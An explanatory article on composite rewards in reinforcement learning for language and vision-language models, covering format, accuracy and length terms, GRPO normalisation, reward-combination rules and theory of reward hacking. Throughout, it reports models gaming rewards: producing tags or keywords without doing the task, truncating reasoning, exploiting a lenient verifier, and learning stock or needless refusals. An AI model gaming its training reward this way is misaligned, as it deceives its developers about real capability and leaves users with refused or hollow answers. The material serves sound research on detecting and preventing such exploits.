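# Composite Reward Functions: How Models Exploit Their Terms, and What Length Penalties and Normalisation Do About It

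## How a reward made of several terms trains a model

A composite reward is a single training score that combines several separately computed terms. Developers use composite rewards to train language models and vision-language models, which also take images or video as input. One term may measure whether the answer is correct, another whether the response has the required layout, and a third how long it is. Training pushes the model towards whatever raises the total, and the total can rise without the model getting better at its task. For example, an object detector may score higher by listing far more objects than the image contains. Designers respond by penalising count or length and by normalising the scores in different ways, but models exploit some of these remedies too.

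### From prompt to update

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The training program gives the policy a prompt, such as a maths problem, and samples several complete outputs, called rollouts. A reward function gives each rollout a numerical score. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and moves on to the next prompt.

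In this loop, the policy learns only from scores on its own attempts and is never shown a correct solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 training steps with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, or more than five million outputs in total. A habit that scores only slightly above the alternatives is therefore reinforced a little, thousands of times.

The intended objective is what the designers want. Where they can, they measure it separately from the training reward, usually on a benchmark. One term of a composite reward normally measures success at the task, and the others are auxiliary terms.

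### What the usual terms measure

A format term checks a response's layout. In an example from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely available piece of training software, the reasoning must be inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. A response with this layout scores 1 whatever the tags contain, because the check only matches a text pattern. A response that correctly works out (3 + 1) × 2 = 8 in plain prose scores 0 because it has no tags. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check for questions about video. It gives 0.5 for the basic layout and 1.0 only if every tag appears exactly once and the reasoning contains six set phrases, including "Global Search" and "Final Alignment".

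An accuracy term compares the answer with a reference. In Hugging Face's example, the program extracts the model's boxed final answer. A boxed 2 scores 1 when the reference is 2, and a boxed 6 scores 0 when the reference is 5. For code, the program can instead run the model's solution against test cases.

When the answer is a region of an image or a stretch of video, a yes-or-no check is too coarse, so designers measure overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 units of area and cover 150, so their IoU is one third, although half of each box lies on the other. IoU works the same way for time. A predicted interval from second 10 to second 20 also scores one third against a true interval from second 15 to second 25.

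Many tasks ask for a list of items, and a model can include wrong items or leave out right ones. Precision is the share of the model's items that are right, and recall is the share of the right items that the model gave. Suppose a photograph holds five dogs and the model draws eight boxes, four of which each find a different dog. Precision is 4/8, recall is 4/5, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.62. *Evaluation metrics and statistical tests for machine learning* explains that a box counts as correct only if its IoU with a real object passes a threshold, often 0.5, and that when several boxes land on the same object, only the best one counts and the rest are false positives.

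Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detection, depends on how a detector ranks its boxes as well as on whether they are correct. A conventional detector attaches a confidence score to each box. For each category of object, the evaluator sorts the boxes from most to least confident and computes precision and recall after each one. Average precision is roughly the average height of the resulting precision-recall curve. For example, if a picture contains two dogs and the detector's three boxes are ranked right, wrong, right, precision is 1 when recall reaches 1/2 and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, which averages to 0.83. If the wrong box were ranked last, average precision would be 1. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all categories.

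Mean average precision (mAP) suits vision-language models badly because it ranks boxes by confidence, and these models write their boxes as text without confidence scores. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting waste in images, reports precision, recall and F1 for such models instead of mAP, on the ground that mAP would depend on the arbitrary order of the boxes. Yet *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already used mAP as a training reward for this kind of model.

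Length terms take several forms. Li and colleagues give a full score of 1 to any response of up to 1,596 tokens, after which the score falls linearly to 0 at 4,096. A response of 2,846 tokens scores 0.5. A response of 300 tokens scores the same as one of 1,500, which is deliberate because rewarding brevity itself would encourage the model to cut too much. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) instead uses a term that is 1 between a lower and an upper length limit and 0 outside them.

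### Format plus accuracy

Rewards that pair an accuracy term with a format term spread with *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. The reward was the sum of the two terms, weighted equally, and the format term rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside tags. DeepSeek left out learned reward models, neural networks that grade responses, because it had found them open to reward hacking in large training runs. (Reward hacking means raising the training reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended objective, or that harms it.) During training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

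The recipe was inexpensive and easy to copy. Within months, Shen and colleagues applied it to images, using IoU as the accuracy term for the task of finding the one object that a sentence describes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now includes the R1-Zero set-up as a ready-made configuration. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the format term and scores only correctness, on the view that format rewards can hinder exploration.

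### The advantage of a rollout

A raw score of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem every rollout may reach it; on a hard one it may be the best result by far. Older methods handled this by training a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second network and compared the rollouts for one prompt with each other. Their method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It gives rollout *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, the advantage

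*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update, and its magnitude determines the size. In the basic version, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it belongs to a useful step. Other parts of the method limit how far the policy can move in one update.

Here is the calculation for four rollouts on one maths problem, with format and accuracy worth one point each.

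| Rollout | Format | Accuracy | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tags, right answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B: tags, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: tags, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: no tags, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1. The squared distances from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 0.71. Training makes A more probable and D less probable, while B and C, which sit at the group's average, have no effect either way. (Conventions differ a little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides the squared distances by the number of rollouts, as here. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, divide by one fewer, which would give ±1.22. The order of the rollouts stays the same.)

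If the problem is harder and A also gets it wrong, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75, and the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three tagged rollouts and −1.73 for D. Three wrong answers now get a positive update. The update depends only on the tags, and because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, it would be just as large if the format term had a tenth of the weight.

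### Why designers add terms at all

With accuracy as the only term, that last group would have scored 0, 0, 0, 0. Every advantage would be zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. This problem of sparse success is worst early in training and on hard tasks. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the plain right-or-wrong reward as simple but noisy for this reason, and *PDCR* (2026), on reasoning about images, adds that a single score at the end gives no guidance about individual steps.

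Auxiliary terms fill the gap by rewarding something the policy can achieve sooner. *CAS* (2026) explicitly uses this idea in its reward for a model that answers questions by searching. A right answer earns 1 in valid format and 0.8 in broken format. A wrong answer earns 0.2 if its format is valid, or 0.1 if the format is broken but the response marks off an answer. This partial credit steers the policy towards the format before it can answer the questions, and it is small enough that no wrong answer can outscore a right one.

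Format terms also have a practical purpose, because a program must find an answer before it can grade it. The more a reward measures, the more it depends on the format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training models after their initial pretraining, describes software that passed the reward function only the model's text and the reference answer. The developers had to extract every other signal, such as the cost of the model's tool calls, from the transcript.

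Long responses and calls to outside tools take time and computing power, so some rewards include terms for them. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against figures, has separate terms for format, length and tool use, each with a weight of 0.1. Its tool term favours correct rollouts that made about as few calls as the one with the fewest in their group.

Designers may also add a term because they want what it rewards for its own sake, as with readability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the successor model DeepSeek-AI added a term equal to the share of words in the target language. Tests showed that the term slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it because people prefer text they can read. A fall in accuracy therefore does not always mean that an auxiliary term has failed, since the designers may have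 accepted the loss to get the behaviour the term rewards.

Some terms exist only to stop the model from exploiting another term. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a medical model with a reward that included a length term. The model began repeating phrases to raise its score, so they added a penalty for repetition.

### Sum, product and gate

The designer has to combine the terms into one number, most commonly with a weighted sum, which multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results. *OmniSapiens* (2026), a model for interpreting social behaviour, uses 0.8 times the task score plus 0.2 times the format score plus 0.75 times a length term that penalises overlong responses. Weighted sums are easy to read and tune, but each term adds to the total regardless of the others. As *What Broke & Why* puts it, such a sum "describes a good agent without requiring one". For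 example, a rollout can earn its format points with a wrong answer.

A product reward multiplies its terms, so a low value in one scales down the whole reward. For object detection, Shen and colleagues multiply mAP by a count penalty, min(1, number of real objects / number of predicted objects). If the image contains five objects and the model predicts ten, this factor is one half, which halves the mAP.

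A gate gives credit for one term only if another has reached a set level. In Liu and colleagues' version, the auxiliary term keeps its value if the more important term is at least *t*, and otherwise becomes 0. After running experiments, they recommend gates when one term is much easier to satisfy than another.

The three rules treat the same rollouts quite differently, as the table below shows. The accuracy term *a* is 0 or 1, and the brevity term *b* is 1 for a short response and 0.2 for a long one.

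| Rollout | Sum: *a* + 0.5*b* | Product: *a* × *b* | Gate: *a* + 0.5*b*, with *b* counted only if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right, long | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, a policy that cannot solve the problem still earns more reward for a shorter answer. The product and the gate both remove that incentive, but this product cuts the reward for a long correct answer by four fifths. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) argues against sums because a gain on length can cancel a loss of quality, and against pure products because a single zero makes the whole reward zero. Its own reward multiplies factors that penalise faulty or redundant steps, and keeps each of those factors above zero.

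A product can also give the same reward as a gate. Multiplying *a* by (1 + 0.5*b*) instead of by *b* makes the product column identical to the gate column. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proves that multiplying and gating are equivalent whenever the task score can only be 0 or 1.

They differ when the task score is graded, as with IoU or the share of tests that a program passes. A hard gate then needs a threshold, and a rollout just above it gets full credit for brevity while one just below gets none. *CONCUR* (2026) makes this change less abrupt by capping the auxiliary term at the main score whenever the main score is below one half. A program that passes 30% of its tests can then get at most 0.3 for being short.

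## What counts as exploiting a composite reward

A policy exploits a composite reward when its training reward rises while the intended objective, measured separately, stalls or falls. Both conditions are necessary because training reward also rises in every successful run, and a falling benchmark score may only mean that training is going badly.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats a rising score with falling task performance as the typical warning sign, but adds that it misses some cases. An exploit may be present when training starts, or the score may rise while quality stays the same. In one production system, automatically revising a prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. The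 model's parameters did not change in this case, but the pattern is the same in training.

Whether a policy counts as exploiting a reward also depends on what it is compared with. Under a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than a reference policy, such as the model before training. Suppose accuracy climbs from 40% to 60% and then falls to 50% while the reward keeps rising. If training ends there, the final policy still beats the reference, so by that standard no hacking has occurred. By the definition given earlier, the policy exploited the reward in the second half of the run, and the designers lost ten percentage points of accuracy.

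A gap between the reward and the objective doesn't count as exploitation by itself either. If the reward equals the true score plus a constant, it ranks all outputs correctly, and Wahi points out that optimising it does no harm. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean. The separate measurement is also imperfect, because a benchmark or an expert review only approximates what the designers want.

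### Trade-offs, noise and interference

Suppose the reward is accuracy minus 0.1 for every thousand tokens. Training takes a policy from 80% accuracy at 4,000 tokens to 78% at 2,000, so the reward rises from 0.40 to 0.58 while accuracy falls. Whether this is exploitation depends on whether the 0.1 reflects what the designers want. If they would really give up ten points of accuracy to save a thousand tokens, the policy has improved on their intended objective, because it lost two points of accuracy for a reduction in length they valued at twenty. If they chose 0.1 only because it kept training stable, and care only about accuracy, the policy has become worse on their intended objective.

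A length penalty that suits small changes can also be wrong for large ones. At 0.3 per thousand tokens, the original policy scores −0.40, while one that guesses in 100 tokens and is right 30% of the time scores 0.27. Designers who wanted modestly shorter answers would hardly accept that. They therefore need to write down the intended objective before training, perhaps as a minimum accuracy or as a penalty rate with a range over which it holds. Otherwise they can justify almost any result afterwards by pointing to the weights. DeepSeek's language term was an accepted trade-off in this sense, because the company kept it although it slightly lowered performance.

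Early training is also hard to classify. A policy often learns the required layout before it learns to solve the problems, so for a while the reward rises and accuracy does not. The designers may have planned for this, so it is fairer to wait until the format term has levelled off before judging whether the policy is exploiting the reward. If accuracy is still flat then, the policy has raised its reward only by learning the layout.

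Noise in a reward term differs from a loophole because the policy cannot learn to trigger the errors. If a checker gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, a policy that is right with probability *p* earns 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p* on average. The errors slow learning, but higher accuracy still earns more reward. A checker that wrongly accepts every answer ending in a certain phrase is much more dangerous, even if it makes fewer mistakes at first, because the policy can learn to write the phrase.

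The benchmark score is also noisy. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point fall is weak evidence of a real decline. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

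Terms can also interfere with each other without being exploited. A strict layout may use up tokens that the model needs for reasoning, or large swings in one term may mask the signal from another. An added term can even make training collapse, as in the agent experiment described under "How group normalisation makes small terms large". Accuracy stalls in these cases too, and removing the term may restore it, so removing a term is not enough to distinguish interference from exploitation. Reading the highest-scoring rollouts is more informative, because they show whether the policy scores well by doing something the designers would reject or is attempting the task as intended and doing it worse.

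### The rate of exchange between terms

In a weighted sum, *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂, a policy can make up for a loss of *d* on the first term by gaining *d* × *w*₁/*w*₂ on the second. The weights therefore set the trade-off between the terms, whether or not the designers thought of them that way. A product sets a different trade-off, as the three answers below show. The task is to find an event in a video. Overlap is the IoU between the predicted and true intervals, and brevity runs from 0 to 1.

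| Answer | Overlap | Brevity | Sum: overlap + 0.5 × brevity | Product: overlap × brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| Hasty | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Blind guess | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The hasty answer loses 0.2 on overlap but gains 0.25 from brevity, so its total reward is higher. A brevity weight below 0.4 would reverse the order.

The product gives the blind guess a reward of zero, but it also ranks the hasty answer above the careful one, and by a wider margin. A product stays the same if one term halves and the other doubles, and the hasty answer has twice the brevity of the careful one but only a quarter less overlap. Changing a weight cannot fix this, since multiplying one term by a constant scales every answer's reward by the same factor. An exponent changes the terms' relative influence, so if the designers cube the overlap, the careful answer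 scores 0.26 and the hasty one 0.22.

The two rules also create incentives at different stages of training. A sum gives the same reward for brevity however bad the answer is. In a product, extra brevity adds little reward when overlap is low and the most when overlap is high, so the incentive to shorten answers is strongest for a policy that already does the task well.

Designers sometimes check that no wrong answer can outscore a right one. This is a sensible precaution, but a reward that passes the check can still favour a less accurate policy. The earlier sum, accuracy plus half of brevity, passes. Suppose brevity is again 0.2 for a long response and 1 for a short one. A policy that writes long responses and is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70, while one that writes short responses and is right 40% of the time averages 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.90. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises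 the average reward, so it favours the second policy.

Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right reverses this result, and the averages become 0.66 and 0.60. A policy can still gain reward by giving up accuracy for brevity, but it can give up less. The short-answer policy would win again if it were right 45% of the time.

### When two rewards can come apart

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference that the true objective gives. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had asked how far a reward can depart from the true one before optimising it becomes unsafe. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if there are policies π and π′ with

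*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J* is the average total reward. In words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the training reward can never reduce the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room's true value is 1 and the proxy reward omits only the kitchen, the true and proxy rewards are an unhackable pair. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. Rewarding the three rooms equally is unhackable when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the proxy then rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom more than cleaning the kitchen, although the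 kitchen is worth more than both together.

These verdicts assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can clean rooms with some probability instead, even the reward that omits only the kitchen, which looked harmless, becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 and has a true value of 1. It outscores a robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which scores 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9.

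Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary a little in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, however, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one.

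The theorem does not rule out every imperfect composite reward for language models, even though they sample tokens probabilistically. It assumes that policies can vary in every direction, which would mean changing each token's probability in each context independently. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible contexts. For restricted infinite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues give one example in which a safe simplified reward exists and one in which none does.

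The definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. If the designers' true penalty for a thousand tokens is 0.10 and the reward subtracts 0.11, the pair is hackable, although the harm may be negligible. A harmful change of policy may also exist without training ever finding it. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising a hand-built substitute reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

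### Features the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much damage a reward can do when it omits attributes of the world that people care about. In the paper's model, the reward includes only some of these attributes, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The optimiser raises the included attributes as high as it can. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could lower it further to raise the included ones.

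They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, but the reward counts only revenue and engagement. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8, for a true total of 17.6. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the true total, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. By then the reward has risen from 4 to 10, but it can still rise to 14.1. It reaches that maximum when diversity and well-being have fallen to zero, and the true total is then also 14.1, lower than at the start.

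Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point using sensitivity, the true value the designers gain from an attribute per unit of the limited resource it uses. In the example, revenue starts with a sensitivity of 0.25 and diversity with 0.07, so trading diversity for revenue adds value. When both attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and every further exchange loses value. A fixed reward cannot reflect this loss because it gives the omitted attributes no value at any level.

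Their main theorem gives two conditions under which such losses have no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any fixed, incomplete reward then eventually drives true value below any chosen level. They also prove that a designer can avoid this by holding the omitted attributes constant, or by regularly changing the reward to cover whichever attributes are currently most sensitive, provided the optimiser wastes nothing and does not move too fast.

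For language models, the theorem is best read as a warning about long training on a fixed reward, because it describes optimisation carried to its limit and real runs stop much earlier. It also assumes a fixed resource to divide up, which doesn't always exist, since a model that reasons better may become more accurate and more concise at once. Many measures also have a floor. For example, a detector that lists too many objects can lose precision, but not below zero. The theorem fits best where there is a real budget, such as a cap on tokens.

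### Added terms that keep the best policy

Adding rewards to guide learning, known as reward shaping, can change which policy is best, although one kind of added term provably does not. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simple example in which a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. The designers add 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so riding back and forth earns 1 point each time and, if continued forever, beats reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle rode in circles for this reason.

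Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the cure. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, for example one that grows as the goal gets nearer. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A step forward then earns 3 extra points and a step back loses them again. Over a sequence of *T* steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s<sub>T</sub>*) − Φ(*s*₀).

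This sum depends only on where the sequence starts and ends. For the best policy to stay the same, the end must not matter either. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that tasks that end usually meet this condition by giving every final state a potential of zero, while tasks that never end need bounded potentials. Every policy then gets the same total bonus from the same start. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added term can change the best policy, unless it only rescales the reward.

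In text generation, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. If a finished response has a potential of zero, the bonuses over the whole response add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every rollout in a GRPO group. Subtracting the group's mean then removes them. So a potential-based term can affect training only if the training method credits individual tokens or steps. The usual terms for format, length and number of items give different amounts to different finished responses, and the theorem does not apply to them.

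*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) has this problem. It claims the guarantee for a bonus on the quality of a whole reasoning chain under GRPO, setting the potential to zero for the question and to the bonus for the finished response. But if two equally correct responses earn bonuses of 0.2 and 0.9, their totals differ by 0.7, which the classical condition rules out. The bonus may be harmless for some other reason, for instance if it never changes the order of right and wrong answers, but the cancelling of potentials does not prove that it is.

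*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on length, estimated token by token. It states the conditions more carefully, requiring the potential to stay fixed during training and the bonus to use the same discount factor as the main reward. A term that meets these conditions can change how a model learns, but it does not reward responses for being short. To make the best policy itself more concise, designers have to change the objective and accept the risks.

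The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not how learning proceeds. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with small agents that had to cross a grid while seeing only the cells around them. In 20 runs with a bonus that rewarded steps towards the goal without penalising steps away, none of the agents learned the task. An agent could get about 2 points by moving back and forth between two cells, but at most 1 for reaching the goal.

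Proper potentials avoided that problem but had side effects. With a potential based on straight-line distance, agents fell into lava more than twice as often early in training. Falling in ended the episode, and because the potential must be zero when an episode ends, a fall halfway along the route earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The difference cancelled out over a whole episode, as the theorem guarantees, but the untrained agents were responding to single steps. Language models are very different from these agents, but their training also stops well short of the best possible policy, so a guarantee about that policy implies little about the trained model.

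### Errors in automatic verifiers

Even a reward with a single accuracy term can go wrong if the program that checks the answers makes mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones. Let *p* be the share of responses it accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The reward is *p*, and true correctness is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 50% to 80% while *q* grows from 20% to 60%, correctness falls from 40% to 32%. In general, correctness falls as reward rises whenever 1 − *q* shrinks by a larger factor than *p* grows.

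Moya and colleagues identify two causes of that shift. First, accepted errors earn reward, so the more common they are, the more they influence the next update. Second, an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, if the model represents correct responses and accepted errors similarly. In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness improved together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

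They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. The exploit was very easy to find because the researchers had first trained the model on examples that included it. The result therefore shows how completely a policy can adopt an available exploit, not how often one would arise in ordinary training.

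Their most general result explains why the intended objective needs a separate measurement. Two cases can share a verifier and differ only in whether some of the responses it accepts are wrong. The rewards are then identical, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same records. No monitor that uses only those records can tell the cases apart, however detailed the records are, and no correction based on them can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. Logging each term of a composite reward separately does not solve this problem unless one of the terms adds new information about correctness.

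Checking some accepted responses independently does bring in such information. Moya and colleagues used these audits to push the policy away from the errors they found, while changing the growth in acceptance as little as possible. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The proof behind the method assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, idealised training without sampling noise, and audits that cover all the errors the policy makes. The method also worked with partial audits, which don't meet the last assumption, but this was on a task where a program could supply the true answer every time.

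## Format, reasoning-length and evidence terms satisfied without doing the task

A training run may score millions of rollouts, so designers favour checks that a program can run almost instantly, such as whether a response has the right tags, how many tokens it contains, and whether certain words occur in it. Before training, these features often accompany real work. For example, a long passage between the reasoning tags usually contains reasoning. Training weakens this link because a policy can earn the same reward by producing the features without the work, often in fewer tokens.

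Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model to reason and then predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. With reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so they first fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning followed by an answer. A model trained to output only the answer was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.35% for the best model that reasoned first, which suggests that a reward for accuracy gave little incentive to reason.

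In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), rewarding only the outcome drove the length of responses to audio questions towards zero, and the responses lost their reasoning altogether. Adding a reward for good reasoning steps without a length penalty made the responses grow out of control in length.

### Refusals and keywords in questions about images

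In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on questions about charts with a reward that checked only the format of its responses. The reward grew 4.7-fold, while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Accuracy rose by 0.17 per unit of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that also checked the answer. The 4.7-fold increase partly reflects a low starting point, since a model that rarely uses the required format at first can easily multiply its format score. But the model clearly learned the format much faster than it learned to read charts, and a judge model rated its responses lower than those from before reinforcement learning.

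Their main experiments used questions about images that the model should answer if they are harmless and refuse if they are risky. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters (2B to 32B), first on example responses and then with GRPO on one of three rewards. The simplest, R1, scores only whether the response is a refusal:

| Prompt | Refusal | Any other response |
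|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

A response counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "I cannot" or "unable to". All three rewards also deduct 0.01 per word and 0.3 for very repetitive text, and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words. Since R1 ignores what an answer says, six irrelevant words in reply to a harmless question earn 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.06 = 1.54, while a correct explanation of 100 words earns 0.60.

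Under R1, refusing can also earn more than answering when the policy cannot distinguish risky prompts from harmless ones. If a prompt is risky with probability *p* and otherwise harmless, refusing earns 4.5*p* − 1.5 on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5*p*, so refusing earns more once *p* exceeds one third. In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 36% were risky, so a policy that ignored the images would earn more by refusing everything than by answering everything. If an answer is 90 words longer than a refusal, the deduction per word lowers the threshold to 23%.

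GRPO changes this calculation somewhat, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the stakes of risky and harmless prompts more equal. The division also makes the length deduction matter more. When all eight rollouts for a harmless prompt answer it, their rewards usually differ only because of length, so the update favours the shortest. Every reward in the comparison included this deduction, so the experiments cannot show how much of the damage it caused.

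The second reward, R2, halves a revised set of refusal scores and rewards answering ambiguous prompts more than refusing them. It also adds 3 times the square root of the fraction of a reference answer's words that appear in the response, so a response containing a quarter of those words gets half of this term's maximum.

R3 adds a keyword check for visual evidence, based on a larger model's list of the things visible in each image, about 19 on average. One term rewards the response for mentioning listed things. Another deducts for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference, so a correct observation in unexpected words counts as a hallucination. For a list of 19, the first mention adds about 0.17 to the reward, while the extra word subtracts 0.01. The policy can earn this reward without using the object in its answer.

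Yao and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter model as a judge. They gave it the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer, and it classified each response as hacking or not. Hacking included irrelevant answers, needless refusals and stock refusals. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of all responses judged to be hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among only those prompts where the new response gets a higher training reward than the one from before reinforcement learning. Suppose the judge finds hacking in 40 of 100 responses, and the new response gets a higher reward on 60 prompts, including 30 of those 40. The RHR is then 40% and the NRFR is 50%, so the gains in reward fall disproportionately on bad responses.

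On test prompts without ambiguous cases, the hacking rates were:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refusal or not | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2: also checks words from the reference | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3: also checks keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but increasing model size did not fix R1. Even for the 32B model, the judge preferred the old response to the new one on 54.9% of prompts in a direct comparison. Under R2, average response quality rose at every size, although the 32B model still did worse than before on 26.4% of prompts. Ambiguous prompts raised hacking rates further, to 48.1% for the 2B model under R1 and 36.7% under R3.

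The difference between R2 and R3 is small. For the 2B model, it is 2.2 percentage points on 320 test prompts, or seven responses, which could easily be chance. But R3 did worse at all four sizes, and the way its terms work plausibly explains why. Yao and colleagues conclude that an unreliable check for evidence can be worse than having no check.

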